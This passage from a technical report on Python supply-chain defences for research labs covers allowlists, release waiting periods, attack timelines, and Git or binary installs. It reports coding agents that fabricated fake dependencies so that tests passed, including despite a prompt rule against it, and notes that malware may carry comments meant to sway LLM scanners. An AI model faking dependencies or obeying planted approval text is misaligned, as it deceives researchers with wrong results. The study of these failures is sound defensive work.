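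Gemma 4 31B's accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. It made no mistakes when asked only for a verdict. Asking it to explore several lines of reasoning lowered its F1 score from 1 to 0.15. F1 combines missed malware and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.99 across all its configurations.

These results probably understate what current models can do, because most of the 13 tested were small and even GPT-4.1 was old by late 2026. But the test was easy in one respect. Ryan and colleagues chose harmless packages of at most 260 lines to match the malware, which is usually short, and gave the models one file from each package. A hijacked release of a large library has a few malicious lines among thousands of legitimate ones. Comparing a release with the previous one would help, because the model would have far less code to read.

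A laboratory should test its chosen model and prompt on known malware and on packages its researchers use, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt. The attacker writes the text the model reads and can include comments meant to make it approve the package. A warning from the model is therefore a good reason to hold a package back, but its approval shouldn't be enough to admit an unfamiliar one.

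### Package names that models invent

Language models also add to the approval queue, because they recommend packages that don't exist. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues examined 576,000 code samples from 16 models and found that 5.2% of the package names from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models were invented. They counted 205,474 different invented names.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names they gave against the live indexes. All five, including an open one, invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the names, and between 4.4% and 6.0% for Python alone. Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight smaller open models invented 24.7% of the Python package names they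 gave. The study didn't count modules that come with Python as invented, which would have raised the figure to 32.3%. A laboratory that runs a small coding model on its own machines should expect a rate closer to 24.7%.

An attacker can predict many of the package names that models invent. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, 88 of them for Python. Of the 104, 54 differed from a real package's name by a single character. So far attackers seem to have used few of the invented names. Of 2,282 such names, 25 were registered about six months later, and one of those packages is known to have contained malware. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously been used for malware and later removed from the indexes.

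An allowlist blocks an invented package name even if an attacker has registered it, because nobody has approved it. Checking only that the package exists is much weaker. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes to prevent invented names by checking them while the model is writing, but if the check relies on PyPI's list of packages, an attacker can make a name valid by registering it. A hurried reviewer can make a similar mistake by looking the package up, seeing a plausible description and approving it. The question about where the researcher found the name is meant to catch that mistake.

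Models invent version numbers too. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that 27.76% of the dependency upgrades a leading model recommended were invented. An invented version mostly wastes time. It is less dangerous than an invented package because an outsider can't publish a release of someone else's project without first taking it over.

### Coding agents as installers

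A coding agent can run the install command itself, so there may be no person to notice an odd package name. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) reports that agents following a project's setup instructions installed from untrusted package sources almost every time. An allowlist helps only if the agent's machine can't reach those sources.

The number of requests that agents would add is uncertain. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 sets of code changes that agents proposed to public projects. Only 1.3% added a dependency (2.8% in Python projects), but some added many at once. The 7,190 Python proposals contained 1,237 additions of 552 different packages. At that rate, a laboratory whose agents made 1,000 such proposals a week would get about 170 additions, nearly three times the 60 requests in the example above. Many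 would be for packages such as NumPy that are surely on the list already, but the rest would each bring their own dependencies.

The true number could be much higher. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) counted about 24,000 additions by agents in the same collection of proposals, compared with 2,128 in Twist and Zhang's study. It covered more languages and used a different counting method, but these differences may not explain the whole gap. Neither study includes packages that an agent installs to try something out and never records in the project.

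Agents' choices also need checking for ordinary security flaws. Singla and colleagues found that 2.46% of the versions agents added or updated had publicly known vulnerabilities at the time, compared with 1.64% for people. The comparison is loose because the tasks may have differed. A fixed version was already available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. An automatic check against a vulnerability database would catch these choices before they reached a reviewer.

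An agent that can't install a package may write a fake one instead. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested agents on projects that needed a package they had no legitimate way to get, such as one on a company's private server. The agent in SetupX, an existing system, wrote a fake replacement in all 16 runs, and the tests passed. Adding a rule against this to the prompt only reduced the rate to 15 of 24 runs. In a research project, a fake package could make an experiment appear to work while producing wrong results.

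Matter also built a simple agent with a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. With two models, it produced no fakes in 16 runs. An approval queue for agents should therefore come with a tool that files a request and ends or pauses the task. The agent can attach the resolved dependency list and a link to the place where it found the name, which saves the reviewer some time. Combining duplicate requests from different agents would save more work.

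### Research environments, Linux distributions and large firms

Trusted research environments are the closest working precedent for a laboratory's approval queue. In the Turing Institute's Data Safe Haven, the rules depend on how sensitive the data is. At lower tiers, researchers can install anything from PyPI or from CRAN, the main index for R, through a mirror. From Tier 3 upwards, they can install only packages on the allowlist. The Institute preinstalls a core set of broadly useful packages, keeps a second list for particular projects, and allows the dependencies of both through the mirror. Its policy describes the risk from third-party packages as low because the environment is closed and the researchers are vetted, so a laboratory whose machines have open internet access can't assume the same.

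The operators' main complaint in 2023 was duplicated work. Each environment made its own decisions, and the results differed widely. A Scottish one gave no access to CRAN, while Dundee's allowed all of it. The operators suggested sharing their lists, but said they didn't know how to handle versions. UK TRE, a community of people who work on these environments, set up a public register that lists the version and date of each approval and, if it is withdrawn, the date of withdrawal. A workshop was supposed to extend the register, but it did not take place, according to RSE TRE Community's *Package allow lists* (2023).

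The operators also considered letting researchers bring any package they liked into an environment, provided it could be locked down so that no data could leave. Where that wasn't possible, they would keep the list and a procedure for requests.

Linux distributions have much longer experience with approval. In Debian, a volunteer maintainer prepares each package, and the archive team reviews packages that are new to the distribution, largely for licensing problems. Updates first enter a branch called unstable and normally move to testing after 2 to 10 days. A stable release comes out about every two years and gets few changes afterward. Users get well-tested software, but their usual complaint is that it is old. A two-year-old version of PyTorch is often useless for machine learning research.

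The xz attack of 2024 gives some idea of what such a process can catch. An attacker spent years gaining the trust of the developer of xz, a compression tool, and then put a backdoor into two releases. Debian accepted them into its unstable and testing branches, and Fedora into its development versions. An engineer investigating slow logins discovered the backdoor before it reached the distributions' stable releases. Their maintainers had not spotted the malicious code, but their slow release process protected most users.

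Large firms often make a particular employee responsible for each outside package. Google keeps third-party code in one part of its shared repository, records each package's licence and owners, and normally allows only one version of each package across the company. This makes it easy to find and fix every use of a vulnerable package, but someone who needs a newer version may first have to repair other teams' code. The one-version rule would be impractical for researchers who need several PyTorch builds, but naming an owner is useful even in a small group, because that person then has a reason to notice when an approved library changes maintainers.

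### Making the queue shorter

Automatically admitting releases that have been public for some time and belong to widely used projects reduces reviewers' work the most. If this covered 80% of the 540 items, reviewers would have 108 left, or 27 hours of work a week. The popularity threshold has to be high. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. That is about 840 a month, more than many legitimate research libraries get. Download counts also include automated builds and mirrors, and attackers can inflate them.

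A high threshold removes familiar packages from the queue and leaves the obscure ones. Saucer would still need a reviewer, who would have time to look at it properly.

Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues for admitting releases automatically based on their behaviour instead of their age. Sonatype's firewall, which the company sells, analyses each release, admits those that look normal and quarantines suspicious ones until it or a reviewer clears them. The article gives no error rates for the firewall, so a buyer should ask for detection and false alarm figures from live use. The article also warns that developers will find ways around a control that slows everything down, and this applies to approval queues as well.

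Shared bundles save work when many people need the same packages. A reviewer can approve a complete lockfile for PyTorch and the libraries that most projects use, and each researcher then requests only what is missing. Organisations could also share approvals through a register like UK TRE's. Another group's malware check is useful anywhere if it includes digests, but its judgement about acceptable risk is less widely useful because the group may have assumed a closed environment. Any mistake in a shared review also affects everyone who relies on it.

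Provenance attestations can let a laboratory approve some package updates automatically. The laboratory records which repository and build workflow produced the approved version of a package, and automatically admits a new version only if its attestation shows the same repository and workflow. This would stop an attacker who steals a publishing token and uploads a package from their own computer, provided the laboratory sends releases without an attestation to a reviewer. Many packages still have no attestations, so reviewers would have a good deal of manual work.

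A matching attestation doesn't show that a release is safe. Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) discusses the attack on Axios, a popular JavaScript library, in which the attacker tricked a maintainer into installing malware and took over the maintainer's logged-in browser sessions. Someone with that much access could change the source code and start the project's normal build, which would produce a valid attestation for a malicious release. The attacker would at least have to leave a change in the repository for others to find, so the article goes too far in calling attestations "worse than useless" here. But attackers have already published malware with valid attestations in the TanStack JavaScript libraries, so an attestation should be one of several conditions for admission.

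Sometimes the researcher doesn't need the package. If they want saucer only for one twenty-line function, they or a coding agent can write that function, and the laboratory avoids nine reviews and all the later updates. If researchers did this for one request in five, the queue in the example would shrink by 108 items a week. The approach suits small, easily tested code such as a file parser or a plotting helper. It is a bad idea for cryptography, where a home-made version can pass every test and still be insecure. Singla and colleagues make the same distinction in their proposed benchmark for agents, which would penalise unnecessary dependencies but would also mark down an agent that writes its own signature check instead of using an approved library.

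## Waiting periods for new releases

A waiting period holds back each new release, usually for three or seven days, in the hope that somebody will find any malware during that time. It needs no reviewers. It works well against hijacked releases of popular packages, which tend to stay available for only hours. It works less well for obscure libraries, and it conflicts with the use of nightly builds.

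### How the filter works

PyPI lists an upload time for every file. With a three-day wait, pip ignores files uploaded in the last three days when it chooses a version, both for the package the researcher named and for its transitive dependencies.

In the tea example, an attacker published a malicious cup 3.1 on Tuesday, and on Thursday a colleague without the lockfile ran `pip install tea` on a rented machine. With a three-day wait on that machine, pip would have skipped cup 3.1 and installed the harmless cup 3.0 from the previous Friday. A seven-day wait would also have ruled out cup 3.0, so pip would have looked for an older version. If tea 1.0 needed cup 3.0 or later, pip would have tried older versions of tea and reported an error if it found no compatible combination old enough.

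The filter uses each file's own upload time, so it also protects against an attacker who adds a malicious wheel to an existing release. Even if the release is ten days old, pip ignores the new wheel because it was uploaded too recently.

pip reads the wait from its configuration file, where three days looks like this:

```
[install]
uploaded-prior-to = P3D
```

The equivalent in a uv project's `pyproject.toml` is:

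```
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P3D"
```

pip and uv do not read each other's settings, so a researcher who uses both has to configure both. PyPI recommends setting the wait for the whole machine, so that it applies to every installation without anyone having to remember it. That suits a laptop that someone keeps for years. A GPU machine rented this morning has no such setting unless somebody put it in the container image, and versions of pip before 26.0 do not support the option at all. A uv setting in the project's own files travels with the project, but it does nothing for a `pip install` in the first cell of a notebook.

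An organisation can avoid this problem by enforcing the wait on its internal mirror. The developer Nesbitt's survey of waiting periods across programming languages describes a Ruby package server, gem.coop, that already enforces one. If users add `/cooldown` to the server's address, it holds back new packages for 48 hours, and their installers need no other change.

### Fixed dates and rolling periods

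Some installers accept a fixed date, such as "nothing uploaded after 1 September 2026". The same command should then choose the same versions six months later, as long as the files still exist. This helps researchers rebuild the environment behind a paper, but it also blocks every later security fix. A rolling period, such as "nothing younger than three days", is better for security because it keeps out the newest releases but allows them once they are old enough.

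| Tool | Setting | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| uv | `exclude-newer` | A fixed date, and since version 0.9.17 (December 2025) a rolling period |
| pip | `uploaded-prior-to` | A fixed date since version 26.0 (January 2026), a rolling period since 26.1 |
| Poetry | `solver.min-release-age` | A rolling period since version 2.4.0 |
| Dependabot | `cooldown` | A rolling period since July 2025, now three days by default |

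The developers of conda, another package manager common in scientific computing, were still discussing waiting periods in 2026. Mamba, a faster replacement for the conda command, added them that August. Nesbitt counted at least fourteen names for the setting across the tools that have it, which makes it easy to copy the wrong one.

Unlike the other tools in the table, Dependabot proposes updates but doesn't install anything. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains that Dependabot now waits at least three days after a release before proposing it, unless the project chooses another period. GitHub chose three days to outlast most attacks on popular packages without delaying updates more than necessary. The default protects a lockfile that Dependabot maintains, but not a researcher who types an install command.

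### How long malicious releases last

The table gives times for five attacks on packages used in machine learning. Ultralytics is a computer vision library, Lightning organises training code written in PyTorch, and Microsoft's agent-framework is a library for building AI agents. All clock times are in UTC.

| Release | Published | First noticed | Removed or frozen | Time on PyPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
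| Ultralytics 8.3.41 | 4 December 2024, evening | Within about 12 hours | 5 December, morning | About 12 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March 2026, from 10:39 | 1 h 19 min after upload | 2 h 32 min after upload | 2 h 32 min |
| Lightning 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 | April 2026, time not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | 21 October 2026, about 11:40 | Shortly before 13:00 | 13:23 | About 1 h 43 min |
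| agent-framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 | 17 November 2026, 20:35 and 21:08 | Not given | Between 21:20 and 21:30 | 45 to 55 min |

A wait of one, three or seven days would have blocked every release in the table whose duration is known. For Lightning, OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026) reproduces the company's advisory of 30 April, with instructions to return to version 2.6.1 and replace credentials, but it doesn't give the date the malicious versions appeared or how long they lasted.

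Accounts differ on how long the March attack on LiteLLM left users exposed. LiteLLM's *Security townhall updates* puts it at about 40 minutes, whereas the times in Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* imply almost three hours. The table uses PyPI's figure because PyPI holds the upload records and carried out the quarantine. The choice of figure makes no difference to a one-day wait, but it would matter for a very short one. The code editor VS Code delays automatic extension updates by two hours by default. A wait of that length on PyPI would have stopped agent-framework and the October LiteLLM release, but probably not the March LiteLLM releases.

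*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to a master key that someone at LiteLLM accidentally published in May. LiteLLM noticed the mistake but never revoked the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to get into an internal system and steal a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. Eleven days later the attacker redirected the release process to a malicious repository, using one stolen identity to start the release and another to approve it. LiteLLM normally requires approval from an account tied to a physical device in its office, but it had relaxed that rule earlier the same week to publish more often.

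Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, notes that LiteLLM's official pipeline built and signed the malicious version. A waiting period would have worked here, although GitHub lists compromised build systems among the attacks that one does little to stop. The period begins when a file reaches the index, so its success depends on how soon somebody notices the malware afterwards, and LiteLLM's staff noticed in under an hour and a half. However, the wait would have protected only people who installed from PyPI. LiteLLM's container images, including the one labelled `latest`, remained infected for another hour.

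The malware in the agent-framework releases ran whenever Python started in the affected environment. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) reports that it collected cloud credentials, Hugging Face tokens and secrets from other running processes. Microsoft confirmed the unauthorised releases on 25 November and kept the project's GitHub repository closed as a precaution, according to *Microsoft Agent Framework* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026). The last genuine version, 1.26.0, was five days old at the time of the attack. Researchers with a three-day wait would have received that version, and those with a seven-day wait an older one.

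Reviews of other attacks also suggest that a waiting period could block many malicious releases. The security engineer William Woodruff examined ten supply chain attacks and found that eight had an exposure window of less than a week, according to Nesbitt. GitHub cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, in which a wait could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. In one of GitHub's examples, the September 2025 attack on chalk, debug and other JavaScript packages, the malicious versions lasted about two hours. Together, these packages have more than 2 billion downloads a week.

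These figures are probably too favourable for research code. Incidents are widely reported because the package is popular, and many users and scanners check popular packages. The torchtriton attack lasted five days, so a three-day wait would have failed to block it on the last two. The credential-stealing package that stayed on PyPI from 2021 to 2024 would have outlasted any wait a researcher would accept. For an obscure library, a seven-day wait adds little protection beyond a review by a person or a scanner.

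### The exposure of a large laboratory

A window of less than an hour can still be long enough to infect a large organisation. Suppose a laboratory has 500 researchers, each of whom resolves dependencies from scratch twice a day, and that 5% of these resolutions include a package that an attacker has just hijacked. If the malicious release stays up for 42 minutes, slightly less than agent-framework's did, and installations are spread evenly over the day, the expected number of infections is

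500 × 2 × 0.05 × (42 / 1,440) ≈ 1.5.

The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1.46), or about 77%. For a window as long as LiteLLM's in March, the expected number rises to 5.3 and the chance to more than 99%. A group of 20 researchers with the same habits has about a 6% chance in the 42-minute window.

In practice, installations are not spread evenly through the day. If they all fall within the same eight working hours and the attack comes at a random time of day, the expected number of infected machines is still 1.5, but the chance of at least one infection falls to about 35%. Most attacks then infect no machines in the laboratory, but one that falls within working hours infects four or five. The October LiteLLM release appeared at 4:40 a.m. in California, which was early afternoon in Germany. The agent-framework releases appeared around lunchtime in California.

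The 5% figure is the least certain of these assumptions. It would be reasonable for a package like LiteLLM, which many other packages depend on, but much too high for most libraries. The estimate also covers only people who accept the newest version, so it excludes anyone who installs from a lockfile.

The agent-framework case allows a rough check on the worldwide effect of such a window. According to Read, there were about 41,000 downloads a week, or four a minute, so around 180 would normally occur in 45 minutes. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* points out that build systems are the most exposed, because they often resolve dependencies afresh for each job. The attackers sent the stolen data to a free web service, which captured at most 50 requests. Some downloads came from mirrors, scanners or people with pinned versions, so a request count well below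 180 is plausible, though each request could still contain working keys.

A waiting period reduces the laboratory's 1.5 expected infections to zero if every machine applies it. If a tenth of the installations happen on machines without the setting, the chance of at least one infection is still about 14%. This is another reason to enforce the wait on a mirror.

### Nightly builds under a waiting period

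With a seven-day wait, the newest nightly build that pip will install is a week old. If PyTorch's developers merge a fix on Monday and it appears in Tuesday's nightly, a researcher who needs it can't install it until the following Tuesday. By then, PyTorch has published seven newer builds.

The wait also provides less protection for a nightly build than for a stable release. Fewer people install any one nightly, and many of them move to the next build a day or two later, so each nightly gets less scrutiny in a week.

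A waiting period can also hold back a package whose dependency was uploaded later. If PyTorch uploads a nightly build and then the matching Triton build a few hours later, a one-week wait will leave a few hours when the nightly is old enough to install but Triton is not. During those hours, pip will choose an earlier nightly or report an error. The update tool Renovate has a setting that allows for related packages that arrive shortly after the main one.

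A group that needs last night's build has to exempt it from the wait. uv accepts a separate date or period for individual packages, so a project can exempt torch and its matching Triton build while still requiring everything else to be at least seven days old. The group can also scan the exempted wheels before copying them to internal storage.

### Indexes without upload times

The filter fails if the index does not supply upload times. PyPI could supply them because *PEP 700* added an upload-time field to the standard index format in 2022. Nesbitt credits this for how quickly uv and pip adopted waiting periods. PyTorch's index lacked the field, as did older versions of Artifactory and Nexus.

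An installer that finds no upload time for a file must either refuse the file or install it without checking its age. Both pip and uv refuse it. A researcher who has set a three-day waiting period can therefore get an error when installing a two-year-old release of PyTorch if its upload time is missing.

Upgrading an internal mirror may solve the problem, but an administrator should test it rather than rely on the version number. *PEP 700* added upload times only to the JSON form of a package listing, so a server that offers only the older HTML form can't supply them. To test the mirror, the administrator can request the JSON listing for one package and look for `upload-time` beside each file. The times also have to be PyPI's, because if a caching proxy reported when it had fetched each file, an old package would look new to the first researcher who requested it.

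Pruna, a company that makes software for compressing models, applies its waiting period to releases from PyPI but not to packages from other indexes. Bundler, the main dependency manager for Ruby, has a built-in option to set the wait separately for each package source, so projects don't need a list of exceptions for private servers.

This exemption is sensible for most groups because only the PyTorch team can add files to PyTorch's index, whereas anyone can publish on PyPI. A seven-day wait on PyPI alone would still have stopped the torchtriton attack, because the malicious copy was on PyPI.

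The exemption leaves two gaps. First, an attacker who took over PyTorch's release process could publish a build that machines with the exemption would install immediately. Second, with uv's default search order, a project that lists PyTorch's index also takes that index's copies of PyPI packages without a wait, so a hijacked release could get in if PyTorch copied it soon after it appeared. Marking the index as `explicit` and assigning only the necessary packages to it closes most of the second gap.

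### Delayed security fixes

A waiting period delays security fixes as much as malware. PyPI acknowledges this and recommends combining the wait with a vulnerability scanner, so that somebody notices when an urgent fix is available. Dependabot and Renovate skip the wait for security updates by default. They identify these updates from published advisories, so an attacker can't avoid the wait just by describing a malicious release as a security fix.

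For a manual installation, PyPI suggests setting the period to zero days and naming the exact version:

```
python -m pip install --uploaded-prior-to=P0D simplepackage==26.3.31
```

This command also lifts the wait for the package's dependencies, because the option applies to the whole installation. If a dependency was hijacked an hour ago, pip may install the hijacked version along with the fix. Adding `--no-deps` prevents this when the existing dependencies are still suitable, and uv avoids the problem with a setting that applies to individual packages.

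Package managers for other languages handle exemptions more neatly. Hex, the package manager for Elixir, automatically lifts the wait for a package if the version in the lockfile has a security advisory. Cargo, the package manager for Rust, has an experimental waiting period that users can bypass by requesting one exact release, and the lockfile records the choice. The exemption covers only that release, so nobody has to remember to remove it later.

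In research the delay is usually tolerable, but a public server needs its fixes sooner and should have its own settings.

### Who finds the malware

Waiting helps only if somebody else examines the release in the meantime. Critics argue that waiting turns other users into test subjects, and that if everyone waited seven days, any malware would go undetected until the eighth day.

The usual reply is that scanners and security researchers examine new releases without installing them on real machines. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* offers some evidence for this, claiming that the company's automated tools blocked the March LiteLLM releases within seconds of publication.

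But Sonatype's detection protected its own customers, while the releases stayed on PyPI for more than two hours. Sonatype says the first public report came from a GitHub user. According to Integrity360, FutureSearch found the malware because of a bug in it. The `.pth` file started new Python processes, each of which ran the file again, until the infected machine crashed. Without the bug, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

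The person who found the malware then confirmed it with a safer method. Willison (2026) quotes a transcript in which the AI model Claude downloaded LiteLLM 1.82.8 into an isolated container, found the malicious file and advised reporting it to PyPI's security address. This kind of check doesn't require anyone to be infected, and anyone could run it on every new release of the packages they care about.

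To shorten the time between detection and removal, PyPI gives extra weight to reports from trusted reporters and automatically quarantines a package once its reports carry enough weight. This system quarantined telnyx, a library for a telephone and messaging service, after attackers hijacked it in March 2026. Even so, 1 hour and 45 minutes passed before the first report, and almost two more hours before the quarantine. The response to both March attacks was slow mainly because nobody with a working detector told PyPI straight away. Advisory databases are slower still. The Python advisory database published its record for Lightning on 29 June, two months after the company's own advisory.

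The critics are partly right about how detection worked in 2026. Their prediction about universal waiting is less convincing, because many people still install new releases immediately. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs took the latest version, which suggests that attackers will keep finding early victims for some time. If everyone did wait, scanners would have to find nearly every malicious release. A laboratory that relies on a waiting period has good reason to run a scanner and report what it finds.

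### Attackers who wait longer

An attacker who knows the target waits seven days can publish malware that does nothing for ten days. GitHub acknowledges that a waiting period does little against dormant backdoors or sabotage by a project's own maintainers. The backdoored releases of xz were public for about a month before anyone noticed the backdoor, so a waiting period of three or seven days would not have helped.

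Dormant malware is risky for the attacker, however. Scanners can examine the public file the whole time it is dormant. The project's maintainers may notice a release they didn't make, as they could have with agent-framework, for which Read found no matching release in the GitHub repository. Stolen credentials may also stop working before the attacker can publish a second attempt. These risks are lower for an attacker whose code looks like an ordinary bug, and much lower for one who is already a trusted maintainer.

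Malware that runs immediately reaches plenty of machines, so attackers currently have little reason to delay it. They will have more reason if waiting periods become common. Lengthening the waiting period is a poor response, because attackers can extend the delay more easily than researchers can accept older software. Limiting what a package can reach once it runs works equally well whether malware runs immediately or after a delay.

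### Early adoption on GitHub

The best evidence on how projects use waiting periods concerns Dependabot before the three-day default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) started with the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, kept 1,462 active ones with a valid Dependabot configuration, and followed each configuration from July 2025 to April 2026.

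Of these repositories, 135 (9%) adopted a waiting period in the first ten months. Among the 162 that used Dependabot for Python packages, 22 had a waiting period for those packages at the end of the study. Adoption grew fastest in March and April 2026. The attack on the JavaScript library Axios at the end of March may have contributed, but Tanaka and colleagues did not try to separate its effect.

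Few adopters set different delays for major and minor updates, and several that began with such rules later removed them. Among package types with a general delay, counted separately within each repository, 64% used seven days, and the delays ranged from 2 to 42 days. The only changes to the length of the general delay were six increases, all from three or four days to seven. These figures don't show that seven days is the best choice, because it is also the threshold used by zizmor, a tool that checks projects for insecure settings, and many of the projects adopted a wait in response to a recommendation from a tool of this kind.

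Of the 92 adoptions with a known motive, 83 involved security. In 43 of these, the project was responding to a warning from an automated checker. This suggests that a default or a warning would be more useful to a laboratory than written advice. Some projects simply wanted fewer update proposals.

No repository gave up waiting periods completely. Maintainers who removed one usually did so because Dependabot had stopped working or did not support the setting for that type of package, and nearly all restored it later. Only five repositories exempted particular packages. These included packages from the same organisation, cryptographic libraries that needed fast fixes, and a component that was blocking automated tests.

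These are popular projects whose maintainers had already configured an update tool, so they provide little evidence about researchers who install something new every day. A seven-day delay barely affects a project that accepts one batch of updates a week, and no adopter mentioned nightly builds when giving reasons for exemptions.

The study also found that one repository had set `default: 4` instead of `default-days: 4`. The configuration looked correct, but Dependabot did not recognise the setting and applied no delay.

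## Code that enters without passing the package index

Allowlists, internal mirrors and waiting periods control the files that an installer requests from a package index. Machine learning researchers also get code from Git repositories, model repositories and binaries that a package downloads during its build. Scripts that list their own dependencies use an index, but the installer selects versions when the script runs, after any review has finished. Even with a perfect allowlist, a laboratory could therefore run a good deal of code that nobody approved.

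| Route | What the machine fetches | When the code runs | What fixes the content | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git install | Source code | At build and import | Full commit identifier | Internal copy of the repository |
| Build-time download | A source archive, then a binary from another server | At build and import | Digest of the binary itself | Central building |
| Model with Python files | Weights and code | When the model loads | Commit identifier for every repository involved | Remote code off by default |
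| Compiled kernel | A GPU binary | When a program loads it | Commit identifier | Trusted publishers only |
| Self-declaring script | A script, then packages from an index | At each run | Lockfile for the script | Internal mirror |

### Installing from Git

Suppose a research group puts its library, kettle, on GitHub and never publishes it on PyPI. Anyone can install it by giving pip the repository's address and, optionally, a commit, which is one saved state of the code:

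```
pip install git+REPOSITORY_ADDRESS@COMMIT
```

pip copies the repository, builds kettle from source and installs the result. The internal mirror receives requests for kettle's dependencies but never for kettle itself. A waiting period has no upload time to check, and pip's hash-checking mode refuses Git installs.

If the researcher leaves out the commit, pip installs the newest code on the default branch. Naming a branch or tag is not much better, because a maintainer can move either one to different code. A full commit identifier does fix the source code, since Git computes it from the files and their history. (Git normally uses SHA-1 for this, but its version of the algorithm detects the known collision attacks.)

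A commit identifier does not fix the versions of the build dependencies. On GitHub, it also doesn't prove that the code belongs to the project, because the original repository's address can serve a commit that exists only in someone's fork. A reviewer should check that the commit is on one of the project's own branches.

Some Git packages can't be installed from a project's main list of dependencies. *The Prevalence of Code Smells in Machine Learning projects* (2021) reports that pip could not install PyTorch and Apex, an Nvidia library, from the same requirements file, because Apex's installation failed unless PyTorch was already installed. Apex therefore needed a separate install command, which a reviewer who read only the requirements file would miss.

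Researchers often install from Git because they need a change that hasn't been released yet. A few projects offer a better way to get unreleased changes. The developers of vLLM, a library for running language models, publish a wheel for every commit on their main branch. A lockfile can record the wheel's digest, and installing the wheel runs no build code. However, the regular builds are for CUDA 13.2, which doesn't support V100 GPUs.

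### A commit that disappeared

On 29 April 2026, a missing commit stopped work on gptme-contrib, a collection of add-ons for the open-source AI agent gptme. Bob (2026), in *The lockfile that pinned a missing SHA*, describes writing a package on a new branch and trying to commit it. The project's automatic checks first had to install the dependencies, but `uv.lock` pinned gptme to a commit that was no longer on the server, so uv failed before the checks could run on the new code. Bob hadn't changed any dependencies, and every other fresh copy of the project would have failed in the same way.

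Bob did not find out why the commit was missing. A maintainer may rewrite a branch's history or delete a branch after merging it, and the server may later delete commits that no branch or tag contains.

The repair was one command, `uv lock --upgrade-package gptme`, which moved the lockfile to the newest available commit. It also added 36 dependencies and removed 129. Bob attributes this mostly to cleanup among the transitive dependencies, and may well be right. But the project had replaced a commit it had used for some time with the newest one, while the priority was to get the build working. An attacker who controlled a repository could force the same choice by adding malicious code and then removing the older commits. If a coding agent does the repair, it's possible that nobody will look at the new lockfile. *Package security problems for AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent asked to fix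 a build may regenerate the lockfile from unpinned requirements and so pick up new versions.

Bob prefers a weekly job that upgrades gptme and proposes the new lockfile. This would find a missing commit early, but each upgrade would also bring in a week of new code. Pinning to a tag makes the commit less likely to be deleted, though the lockfile should still record the commit in case someone moves the tag.

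A laboratory can avoid losing pinned commits by keeping its own copy of the repository and tagging every commit that a lockfile uses, so that its server never deletes them. Storage costs very little, but the researcher has to make the copy before the commit disappears. A pinned commit also gets no fixes until somebody chooses a newer one.

### Build steps that download a binary

According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to Install Flash-Attention*, the `setup.py` in FlashAttention 2's source distribution tries to download a wheel that matches the machine's Python, PyTorch and CUDA versions from the project's GitHub releases. If none matches, the script compiles the package without telling the user. Dekhtiar and colleagues still described the same mechanism in October 2026.

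pip checks only the digest of the source archive. The same archive, with the same digest, could install a different binary next month if someone replaced the wheel on GitHub. An internal mirror keeps the archive but never sees the wheel, and a waiting period measures the archive's age. Dekhtiar and colleagues add that the arrangement prevents proper provenance tracking.

A participant in *Selecting variant wheels according to a semi-static specification* explained that Nvidia's PyPI entry for cudf-cu12, a GPU data library, was a tiny source distribution whose build dependency, nvidia-stub, found and downloaded the real wheel. The digest in a requirements file then covers almost none of the code the researcher runs.

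A researcher can skip the build step by giving uv the address of the right wheel, and uv then records that wheel's digest. *Flash Attention Setup*, from the Montreal AI research institute Mila, describes this as the faster option. The researcher must match the CUDA, PyTorch and Python versions by hand, and a matching wheel may not exist. In March 2026, FlashAttention 2.8.3 had no pre-built wheels for PyTorch 2.10 or 2.11.

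Compiling flash-attn takes three to five minutes on a 64-core machine, or about two hours without the build tool ninja, according to Dao (2026) in *flash-attn 2.8.3.post1*. *Installing flash-attn without compiling it* describes an attempt on a rented GPU machine that its author abandoned after an hour and a half and $2 of computing. Delays like these make other people's binaries attractive. *Best Practice to install flash attention* recommends first trying wheels from a separate GitHub project, which requires trusting whoever compiled them.

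Newer versions of FlashAttention cause less trouble. PyTorch's *Flash Attention 3 Wheels* announced official wheels on PyTorch's index, and FlashAttention 4 is available from PyPI as a wheel. But version 3 needs an H100 or H800 GPU, and version 4 needs one from the same generation or later, so groups with A100s still depend on version 2.

### Models that contain Python code

To run a model, a program needs code that describes how to use the weights. Hugging Face, the largest public host of models, maintains a library called Transformers that includes this code for many common designs. For a new design, developers can put Python files in the model's repository beside the weights. Transformers downloads and imports those files if the researcher loads the model with `trust_remote_code=True`. The code runs with the researcher's permissions, and pip and uv play no part. (Weight files in Python's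 older pickle format can also run code when a program loads them.)

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted the repositories with custom loading code on five platforms.

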